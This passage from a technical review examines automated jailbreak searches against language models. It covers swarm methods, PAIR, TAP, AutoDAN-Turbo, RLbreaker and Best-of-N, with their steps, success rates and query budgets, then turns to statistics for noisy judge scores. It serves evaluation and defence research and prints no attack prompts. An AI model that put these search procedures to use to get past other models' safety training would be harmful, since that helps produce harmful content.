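These averages can't be right if the program follows the published algorithm, which scores all five starting candidates before it can stop. Huang and colleagues define a query as a submission to the target model, citing *Breaking the Ceiling* (Huang, 2025), an earlier paper by a different Huang. The most likely explanation is that the program tests the starting candidates one at a time and stops at the first success.

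If so, the swarm rules were rarely needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the target that took the most queries, averaged 2.38 per request over 50 requests. That is 119 queries, or 69 more than one each. Any request that gets past the five starting candidates takes at least six queries, which is five more than the minimum, so at most 13 requests can have done so. At least 37 of the 50 ended before the smell or vision step. At the lowest average, 1.12, at most one request can have reached those steps.

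The figures may also count something other than single calls, so they might not be comparable with those of other methods. This is a common problem. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) notes that GCG's "steps" are rounds of optimisation while TAP's are queries to the target model, and calls comparing them directly unfair. Some of the fruit fly paper's figures for rival methods are also odd. GPTFUZZER averaged only 1.32 queries on Grok 3, although it failed on 48% of the requests. Either the average leaves out failed searches, or GPTFUZZER stopped when its own score indicated a success that the final evaluation then rejected.

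The ASRs and the query counts also come from different runs. The guiding score is 20 times a compliance rating from 0 to 5, plus 20 points if the response contains no refusal words, for a maximum of 120. The ASR runs continued until a response scored 120 or the rounds ran out, while the query-count runs stopped at 80. A response rated 3 out of 5 can reach 80 if it contains no refusal words. The low query counts therefore don't show how many queries were needed to get the more harmful responses in the main results.

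Huang and colleagues credit the search with a large gain in their ablation study on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ASR was 18% for the basic prompt style, 60% with the eight lists added and 100% with the search as well. They do not report how many attempts the version without the search was allowed. If it had one attempt per request, the comparison mostly measures the value of trying again. Five independent attempts with a 60% chance each would succeed

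$$1 - 0.4^5 = 99\%$$

of the time, without any swarm. The real figure would be lower if some requests were much harder than others, but the calculation shows why both versions need the same number of attempts. The scoring process matters as well, since leaving out one step that prepares responses for the judge lowered the measured ASR from 100% to 90%.

Other results suggest that the options in the lists matter more than the search. Prompts found on one model worked on other models 76% to 96% of the time, so they can't depend much on fine adjustment to a particular target. *Breaking the Ceiling* used a genetic search over components of strategies and had ASRs of 40% to 80% on the same six models, but both its components and its search were different, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

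A search has more room to help under harder conditions. With a safety filter on both prompts and responses, the fruit fly method's ASR fell to between 22% and 40% on the three models tested. Ma and colleagues rebuilt the method as one of their starting skills and tested it on four newer models. Its ASR averaged 38% and ranged from 0% to 84% when only the top score on a five-point scale counted as a success.

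### The criticism of metaphors

Optimisation researchers have argued about such methods for years. In *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015), Kenneth Sörensen complained of a "tsunami" of supposedly new algorithms based on insects, flowing water and musicians, and warned that this work was leading the field away from scientific rigour. An algorithm's resemblance to the behaviour of bees is no reason to expect it to work well on an unrelated problem, and its special vocabulary can hide that the algorithm already exists.

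Several studies have argued that particular metaphor-based algorithms repeat older methods. Dennis Weyland argued in 2010 that harmony search, which is named after improvising musicians, is a special case of an evolution strategy. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo concluded in 2020 that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms repeat ideas from particle swarm optimisation.

Defenders dispute some of these findings. Geem, one of the inventors of harmony search, replied with Saka and Hasançebi in 2016 that harmony search and evolution strategies have different structures. Defenders also argue more broadly that metaphors have led to useful methods, including genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation. Many critics would agree. One of them, Dorigo, invented ant colony optimisation, which imitates the way ants mark trails.

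The jailbreak methods are open to the same criticism, since each of their named steps has an ordinary equivalent.

| Published name | What the program does | Ordinary name |
|---|---|---|
| Employed bees | Score the paths | Evaluation |
| Onlooker bees | Select good paths and change them | Selection and mutation |
| Scout bees | Replace unchanged paths with random ones | Restart |
| Smell search | Shifts each choice along its list | Mutation |
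| Vision search | Copies choices from the best candidate | Crossover |
| Cauchy mutation | Shifts some choices, occasionally a long way | Mutation |

A familiar algorithm under a new name can still find real failures, which may be all a tester needs. But if a paper attributes its success to the swarm, readers may adopt the swarm rules even when the success came from the list of strategies or the number of attempts.

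### Isolating the swarm's contribution

The missing experiment is simple. It would keep the lists, attacker model, guiding score, stopping rule and query budget the same, and change only how the search chooses its next candidate. Three versions would be enough:

- random choice from the lists, without repeats
- random changes to the best candidate so far
- the full swarm algorithm.

If the second version outperforms the first, learning from the scores helps. If the third outperforms the second, the swarm rules add something beyond ordinary mutation. For the fruit fly method, a fourth version could shuffle every list before the search. If the results stay the same, the original order does not help the numerical steps.

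All versions should start from the same five candidates, and the main comparison should use only requests on which all five fail. Each version would then have up to 50 more queries per request under the fruit fly method's limits. The tester should again compare several runs of each version.

Some evidence suggests that learning from results can beat uninformed choice. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used bandit algorithms, which gradually favour the options that have worked best, to choose among known jailbreaks. These algorithms consistently outperformed a baseline called the "Uniform Priors Attack". The paper also shows that a small trial can mislead. When the researchers tried every jailbreak on a few requests and kept the one that seemed best, an unfavourable order of requests led them to choose a worse jailbreak.

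## Refinement by an attacker model, and repeated sampling as the baseline

Most evolutionary and swarm searches reduce each response to a score before choosing what to try next. An attacker model can also use the text of the response to rewrite the prompt. This takes extra model calls, which are worthwhile only if rewriting achieves more than a series of fresh attempts would.

### Parallel streams in PAIR

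Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023).

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model responds, without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge scores the response, and the search stops if it counts as a jailbreak.
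4. Otherwise the attacker model receives the prompt, the response and the score. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt.

One run of these steps is a stream. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel for at most $K$ rounds each, so it makes at most $NK$ calls to the target model. The standard setting is 30 streams of three rounds, or 90 calls.

Chao and colleagues chose short streams because successes came most often in the first or second round. Beyond 50 rounds, results got worse as the attacker model became stuck in a loop. The first prompt in a stream uses no feedback, so a success there does not come from refinement. Comparing 30 streams of three rounds with 90 streams of one round would show how much the feedback adds.

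On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna 13B as the target, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 7B and none with Claude 2.1. Against Vicuna, PAIR reached 88% with the open model Mixtral as the attacker but only 69% with GPT-3.5, possibly because GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered. Removing the written assessment seemed to lower the success rate from 93% to 87%. However, the paper reports both 88% and 93% for full PAIR with the same attacker and target, so the six-point drop may not be meaningful.

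### Branching and pruning in TAP

A PAIR stream follows one line of revisions, even if an early one was a mistake. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP; Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) explores several revisions of each prompt and drops the weak ones. In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the harmful request, before they use up a call to the target model. The evaluator then scores the target model's responses to the rest from 1 to 10. The search ends if a response scores 10. Otherwise, the ten best prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) calls this a beam search, meaning a tree search that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level.

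If no prompts are off-topic, the first round makes four calls, the second 16 and each later round 40, so ten rounds take up to 340 calls. Pruning usually keeps the number far lower. PAIR is the special case with one new version per round and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target model | PAIR: ASR | Average queries | TAP: ASR | Average queries |
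|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP did better on every model, usually with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it used twice as many, so its lead there doesn't come from the algorithm alone. GPT-4 both guided the search and judged the results, but Mehrotra and colleagues report a similar pattern when they judged the responses by hand.

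Mehrotra and colleagues also tested reduced versions on GPT-4 Turbo. Without the off-topic check, the ASR fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can draw high-scoring responses, so they may push relevant prompts out of the ten places. Without branching, the ASR was 48%, even though they ran that version up to 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded.

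The second result probably exaggerates the value of branching. The version without branching averaged 33.1 queries and failed on 26 of the 50 requests. Even if every success took a single query, the failed requests would have averaged only about 63 queries over 40 runs, or fewer than two per run. This is probably because a run with only one prompt ends as soon as the evaluator discards it. The test therefore compares a tree with a set of very short chains and provides little evidence about longer chains.

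### A memory of earlier attempts

PAIR and TAP start each request from scratch, without using what worked on earlier ones. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a library of what worked and reuses it on later requests. Unlike AutoDAN, it needs only the target model's text output.

The system builds its library from pairs of attempts. When a later prompt scores higher than an earlier one, a language model describes what changed, and the system stores that description under the embedding of the target model's response to the earlier prompt. When the target model responds to a new request, the system retrieves the changes stored under the most similar responses and ranks them by how much each raised the score. The attacker model then uses a change that brought a large gain, combines several that brought moderate gains, or avoids those that barely helped.

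On HarmBench's 400 text requests, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged an ASR of 57.7% across eight target models, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. Its average StrongREJECT score was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the successes can't have been very useful answers.

Before the final test, the system had also used these HarmBench requests to develop its library. It went through all 400 five times, with up to 150 attempts at each, which allows up to 300,000 calls. Counting only the queries per request in the final test therefore omits most of the calls. Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations. On requests from other datasets, the ASR fell by less than four percentage points, so the library's success did not come simply from memorising the test requests.

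### How these methods fare in 2026

All three remain standard baselines. Nafi and colleagues ran them on JailbreakBench under a shared limit of 160 queries. They counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it contained no refusal phrase and a judge model scored it above 9 out of 10.

| Target model | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 68% | 50% |
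| Vicuna 7B | 49% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1% | 24% | 12% |
| Average ASR | 27.5% | 40.7% | 34.8% |
| Average queries | 90.5 | 55.1 | 36.2 |

These results differ sharply from the original ones. TAP came last here on Vicuna 7B, but it had originally succeeded on 98% of requests with the larger Vicuna 13B, under a different judge. Some TAP searches must have stopped early, since TAP averaged only 4.6 queries on Llama 3 8B while failing on 32 of the 100 requests. Either its own evaluator accepted responses that the final judge rejected, or pruning removed all its remaining candidate prompts. PAIR's results are sensitive to its settings.

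*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilds published attacks from their papers, still finds high success rates for PAIR, but also finds that it uses many more tokens than several other methods with competitive rates.

### Learning which edit to make next

Reinforcement learning is another way to use feedback. It trains a policy, which gives the probability of each action in a given situation, by rewarding actions that turn out well. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) applies it to jailbreaks in a system called RLbreaker.

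The state is the embedding of the current prompt. The action is one of five edits: rephrase the prompt, combine it with another, write a similar one, shorten it or expand it. A helper model carries out the edit, so the policy only has to choose one and can be a small neural network. The reward is the similarity between the target model's response and a reference answer from a model without safety training. Each attempt lasts at most five edits.

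An edit may pay off only several steps later, so training credits it with all the rewards that follow, giving less weight to distant ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights fall. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then maximises the average of

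$$\min\big(\rho_t R_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, R_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the chosen edit divided by the old one. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which discourages large changes based on a few lucky results. For example, if an edit had a 20% chance and earned a positive return, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.2 removes any benefit from raising its chance above 24% in one update.

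Chen and colleagues trained RLbreaker's policy on 40% of AdvBench and tested it on the rest, with a limit of 10,000 calls to the target model for training and testing together. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of test requests against Llama 2 70B, compared with 15.0% for GPTFUZZER and 0.9% for PAIR. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 36.9%, 10.3% and 9.1%. RLbreaker had an advantage because it kept trying until GPT-4 accepted a response, and GPT-4 also judged the final results.

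Choosing edits at random gave clearly worse results, and Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained policy. But RLbreaker also starts each test request from prompts it generated during training. The random version had no training phase, so it may have lacked these better starting points. Giving both versions the same starting prompts would separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the prompts.

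### The chance of at least one success

All these methods make many attempts, and many attempts can succeed without any learning. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$ and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_K = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

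If each attempt on a request independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, PAIR's maximum of 90 attempts would produce at least one success on about 60% of requests ($1 - 0.99^{90}$). Reaching 95% would take 299 attempts.

The formula requires each attempt to be a separate draw. If a tester sends the same prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, 90 attempts are one attempt repeated 90 times. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own test. They could not see it by inspecting the responses, because small technical variations made some of them differ. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected runs, the median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio can indicate this fault but doesn't prove it, because a filter may return the same stock refusal every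 time.

Attempts are also not independent within a PAIR stream, where each prompt depends on the last response, or when a provider restricts an account after repeated refusals. Different streams are independent if the attacker model writes them separately under the same conditions, even when their prompts look alike.

A different mistake is to put the average $p$ for a whole set of requests into the formula. Extra attempts help little on requests that already succeed easily, and hardly at all on those with almost no chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats $p$ as varying between requests according to a Beta distribution. If its parameters are $u$ and $v$, the expected success rate after $K$ attempts is

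$$\text{ASR}_K = 1 - \frac{B(u,\, v+K)}{B(u,\, v)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. When $u = 1$, this simplifies to $K/(v+K)$. Setting $v$ to 99 gives an average $p$ of 0.01, as before, but 90 attempts now succeed on only 48% of requests.

### Best-of-N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made repeated sampling an attack in its own right. The method makes small random changes to the text of the harmful request, sends each version once and stops at the first success. It doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts for each. They checked every apparent success by hand, because more attempts give an automatic judge more chances to make a mistake.

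When each request was sent once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, its success rate rose from 50% to 89% over the same range.

Random changes to the prompt and random sampling of the response both contributed. After 500 attempts with random changes, the ASR on three models was between 24% and 68%, which was 3.5 to 22 times the ASR from resampling the unchanged request. Setting the temperature to 0, so that nearly all the variety came from the prompts, lowered the final ASR by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. The successes were mostly due to chance, since only about 30% of the responses were harmful when Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1.

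They found that the ASR followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts $N$:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASRs at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that each tenfold increase in attempts divides $-\log(\text{ASR})$ by about 1.9, which would put the ASR at about 62% after 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts on text to predict the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

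Progress is this slow even though the chance of failure on a single request shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the difference to variation in $p$ across requests. Easy requests succeed early, leaving those with very small chances of success, and averaging over enough of these produces a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law fits cleanly, and attributes an apparent speed-up at very large $N$ to the limited number of requests in the datasets. Forecasting far beyond the number of attempts made is therefore risky.

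### Resampling the unchanged request

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well an attacker could do without changing the prompt. They took the published set of 160 requests whose content they had criticised and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the study that created the set, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

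The 83% and 88% figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to mostly agree. The result also depends on the requests, many of which were not clearly harmful. Only someone who can change the temperature setting can sample at 2.0.

A separate experiment on 100 other requests showed why high temperatures help. As the temperature rose to fairly high settings, the average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20%, but the chance fell for some requests and rose from practically zero to a small positive value for others. With 49 attempts, many requests with a small chance per attempt succeed at least once.

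Plain resampling is not always this strong. In the Best-of-N experiments, its success rate on HarmBench requests at temperature 1 stayed below 20% after 500 attempts. A tester therefore has to measure the baseline on the same requests and target model as the attack, rather than take it from another study.

### A fair baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack that counts the best of $K$ responses be required to beat $K$ resamples of the unchanged request, and they suggest Best-of-N as a stronger test. Neither test is quite enough for a method with an attacker model, because the attacker's first draft may already be better than the plain request. The most informative comparison has the same attacker model write $K$ prompts independently, with the same instructions but no feedback. If refinement doesn't beat that, the method's success is due to the attacker model and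 its instructions.

As with the swarm methods, the versions being compared should differ only in the search itself, so each needs the same number of target calls. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for a shared limit and points out that many published comparisons don't have one because they run each method with its original settings. Calls used to train a policy or build a library should count too, or at least be reported beside the result.

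Refinement and resampling can use different amounts of computation even when they make the same number of target calls. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that refinement also uses calls to rewrite and evaluate prompts, and recommends reporting success at several budgets. When target calls are scarce, as they often are for an outside evaluator, it makes sense to fix their number and report total tokens separately. If money is the constraint, resampling should get the extra attempts that its lower cost allows.

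### Testing defences

The same arithmetic applies to a filter or other defence. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of getting at least one through.

Many tests of defences replay a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts rather than search for new ones, so they show only whether the defence stops the prompts on the list. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence, change the search to suit it and keep trying. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

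Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails this test may still slow down casual misuse. But a developer who claims that a defence is robust needs results from attackers who adapted to it. A low success rate for unmodified PAIR or TAP on a small budget is not enough to support that claim.

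## Spending queries when scores are noisy

A search that keeps the higher-scoring of two candidates can keep the worse one by chance, since each score may come from a single random response. The tester can repeat the test, but every repeat uses a call that could have gone to a new candidate.

### Three sources of error

Scores vary randomly because the target model may happen to give an unusually helpful or unhelpful response, and because the judge may score the same response differently each time. The judge may also be biased, consistently scoring some kinds of response too high or too low.

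Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a target model's responses to the same request vary. He sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models, 20 times each, and had a language model label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one label. With the temperature fixed at 1, 13% to 24% of requests drew more than one label in just five responses. Requests that a model complied with more often also had less stable labels, so scores are likely to get noisier as a search gets closer to success.

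Some of this variation comes from the judge. Larsen checked requests for which the model gave five character-for-character identical responses at temperature 0. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still labeled the identical responses differently for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B.

Judges can be much less consistent when they choose between two similar responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare each pair of responses 50 times, on 29 general tasks rather than safety tests. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. These figures may overstate the random variation, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order of the responses. A judge that tends to prefer the first response would change its verdict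 when the order changed.

Suppose a tester draws $n$ responses to a candidate and has the judge score each one $m$ times. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm} + b^2,$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_J$ are the standard deviations due to the target model and the judge, and $b$ is the judge's bias. More responses reduce both random terms, while more scores per response reduce only the judge's. For example, let $\sigma_T$ be 3 and $\sigma_J$ be 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. One response scored once has a typical random error of 3.2 points. Scoring that response five times lowers the error only to 3.0, but scoring five responses once each lowers it to 1.4.

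No amount of repetition changes $b$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the rate that a yes-or-no judge will report on average. Applied to harmful responses, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0),$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge labels correctly. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7, a true rate of 30% becomes 48% on average, whether the tester draws five responses or 5,000. Consistent scores are no protection, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

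### The precision of a success rate

If a candidate succeeds with probability $p$ and the tester draws $n$ independent responses, the measured success rate has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate $p$. When $p = 0.30$, five responses give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/5} \approx 0.20$. Halving the error takes four times as many responses. Reducing it to 0.05 takes $0.21/0.05^2 = 84$ responses for a single candidate, more than half of a 160-call budget.

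Five responses per candidate are a poor basis for choosing between candidates. If one has a true success rate of 30% and another 50%, the worse one will get the higher measured rate 16% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

The formula also fails when the measured rate is 0 or 1. Five failures in a row give a standard error of zero, although a candidate with a true rate of 30% fails five times in a row 17% of the time. The standard error also covers only random variation on this request, not the judge's bias or the choice of requests. This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating what kinds of randomness a confidence interval includes.

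### Many candidates or many tests

An invented example shows the trade-off. One candidate in ten is strong, with a true success rate of 60%, and the others have a rate of 10%. A tester splits 160 calls equally among the candidates and picks the one with the highest measured rate, breaking ties at random. The table gives the average results.

| Candidates | Tests of each | Chance of picking a strong one | Measured rate of the pick | True rate of the pick |
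|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| 32 | 5 | 89% | 76% | 54% |
| 16 | 10 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | 20 | 57% | 44% | 38% |

With one test each, about 24 candidates succeed, but most of them are weak ones that succeed by chance. With 20 tests each, the tester can easily recognise a strong candidate, but 43% of the time none of the eight candidates is strong. Of the four options, five tests each works best. The best number would change if strong candidates were rarer or closer in quality to the rest.

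If the tester needs only one harmful response, it is better to test each candidate once. A new candidate has a 15% chance of success on average, and one that has already failed is likely to do worse. Repeated tests are worthwhile when the search is choosing parents for new candidates, or when the tester wants to know how reliably a prompt works.

*Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026), a paper on numerical problems, gives the example of a search with 1,024 tests per round, which at the extremes could test 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each. Theoretical studies favour testing many candidates on some smooth mathematical functions, where neighbouring candidates have similar true scores and their errors tend to cancel out. This argument is weaker for prompts, because a small change of wording can turn a success into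 a refusal.

### The winner's curse

In every row of the table above, the chosen candidate looked better than it was. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the candidates are equally good.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 30%, and the tester tries each one five times. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a candidate has at most $k$ successes, then the probability that all 20 do is $F(k)^{20}$.

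| $k$ | One candidate has at most $k$ successes | All 20 have at most $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The average number of successes for the best candidate, $M$, is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\big[1 - F(k)^{20}\big] \approx 1 + 1 + 0.97 + 0.46 + 0.05 = 3.48.$$

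Out of five tries, that is a success rate of about 70%, more than twice the true rate.

Testing the winner again on fresh samples removes this upward bias. With 84 new responses, the measured rate will average 30%, with a standard error of five percentage points. The tester should report this result alone, since adding the original five tries would reintroduce some of the bias. The bias also returns if the tester retests several finalists and reports the best. With four finalists and 20 new responses each, the best would average about 40%.

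The winner's curse may help explain why successful Best-of-N prompts worked only about 30% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

### Resampling, early dropping and re-scoring

The simplest way to reduce noise is to test every candidate a fixed number of times and average the scores. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) also describes an adaptive version, which starts with a few tests of two candidates and adds more until the difference between them is statistically significant. This version needs a limit on the number of tests, because two equally good candidates could otherwise use up the whole budget. Checking for significance after every test also increases the chance of finding a difference that isn't there.

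Successive halving saves calls by dropping weak candidates early. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the procedure, and *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) applies it to ordinary prompts.

1. Divide the calls equally between the rounds.
2. In each round, test all the remaining candidates equally often.
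3. Drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

With 16 candidates and 128 calls, the rounds look like this.

| Round | Candidates | New tests of each | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

The two finalists get 30 tests each, whereas an even split would give every candidate eight. If the budget is 160, 32 calls remain to retest the winner, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 at a true rate of 30%. The greatest risk is dropping a good candidate in the first round, because a candidate with a true rate of 30% fails both of its tests 49% of the time. A graded guiding score or more tests in that round would reduce the risk.

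The winner still needs a final retest when weak candidates are dropped early. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the average scores from successive halving tend to be too low, since a candidate with unlucky early scores is dropped before later scores can offset them. The winner's average can still be too high, because it includes the early scores that helped it win.

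Some jailbreak testers use similar methods to choose between whole attacks. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an entry in a red-teaming competition, used bandit algorithms to divide its limited attempts among strategies. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) orders a library of attacks using their past success rates. Some of its schedulers also learn from earlier requests in the test, but they don't change the order partway through a request.

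Re-scoring survivors is meant to stop a candidate that scored well by luck, as A may have in the genetic algorithm example, from staying in the population indefinitely. If A scored 6 on its first test and 2 on its second, its average would fall to 4 and it would probably be dropped. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that re-scoring should smooth out noise but makes the search slower.

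But re-scoring can make a search worse, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024). Its mathematical analysis covers simple algorithms that replace a candidate's old score each time they test it again. Every new test gives a good parent another chance to score badly and be replaced by a worse child. An algorithm that keeps old scores may keep one that is too high, but it can usually recover because a candidate that really deserves that score is close by. A weak prompt that once scored 10 out of 10 may have no better prompt nearby, in which case it could block all further progress. Averaging the new score with the old ones reduces both risks.

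### BudgetAPO

The right number of tests depends on how noisy the scores are. BudgetAPO, a method for improving ordinary prompts, measures the noise before searching. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's four main steps.

1. Test the starting prompt on 16 questions and calculate the standard deviation of its scores, $\hat{\sigma}$.
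2. Choose the number of questions for each later test, $s = (\hat{\sigma}/\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is the desired standard error. The default $\tau$ is 0.10, and $s$ must be between 10 and 30.
3. Fix a set of $s$ questions and use it for every candidate.
4. In each round, have a language model write two new prompts based on the current prompt's failures. Adopt a new prompt if it scores higher than the current one.

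With a budget of 250 calls, $s = 10$ allows 11 rounds and $s = 25$ only four.

Testing every candidate prompt on the same questions makes the comparison fairer, because no prompt scores higher just from getting easier questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the benefit when comparing two models on a coding test with 164 questions. If the models answer different questions, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Comparing their answers question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A jailbreak search gets this benefit only if it is looking for a prompt that works on many requests.

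Across five models and seven benchmarks, BudgetAPO's prompts scored 63.5% on average with 250 calls, compared with 61.5% for the best rival method. When Liu and colleagues replaced the adaptive rule with a fixed 20 questions on one model, the average fell by 1.8 percentage points. Most of that fall came from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where the score dropped by 8.2 points. They conclude that the rule helps most on noisy tasks. However, all three HotpotQA runs used only ten questions, the minimum, which means the first step had measured little noise. The gain on HotpotQA more likely came from running 11 rounds instead of five.

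The rule needs a change before a jailbreak tester can use it. If the target model refuses the unaltered request 16 times out of 16, $\hat{\sigma}$ is zero and the rule gives the minimum number of tests. But a later candidate that succeeds half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, which requires 25 tests. It would be safer to measure the noise on candidates that sometimes succeed, and again as the search progresses.

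### Noise over a whole search

A long search repeats the winner's curse at every step. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) is a study of this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In most of the experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round and tested them on the same small set of questions every time. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 other questions.

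When the model selected its instructions on 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse, so many apparent improvements were luck.

The usual rule, greedy acceptance, adopts the best new version if it scores at all higher than the current one. Hu and Tang compared it with stricter rules, including these three:

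- The McNemar test accepts a version only if its advantage is statistically significant.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a version on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The Bayes gate uses results from pilot runs to estimate the real gain, and accepts a version only if both the estimated and measured gains are positive.

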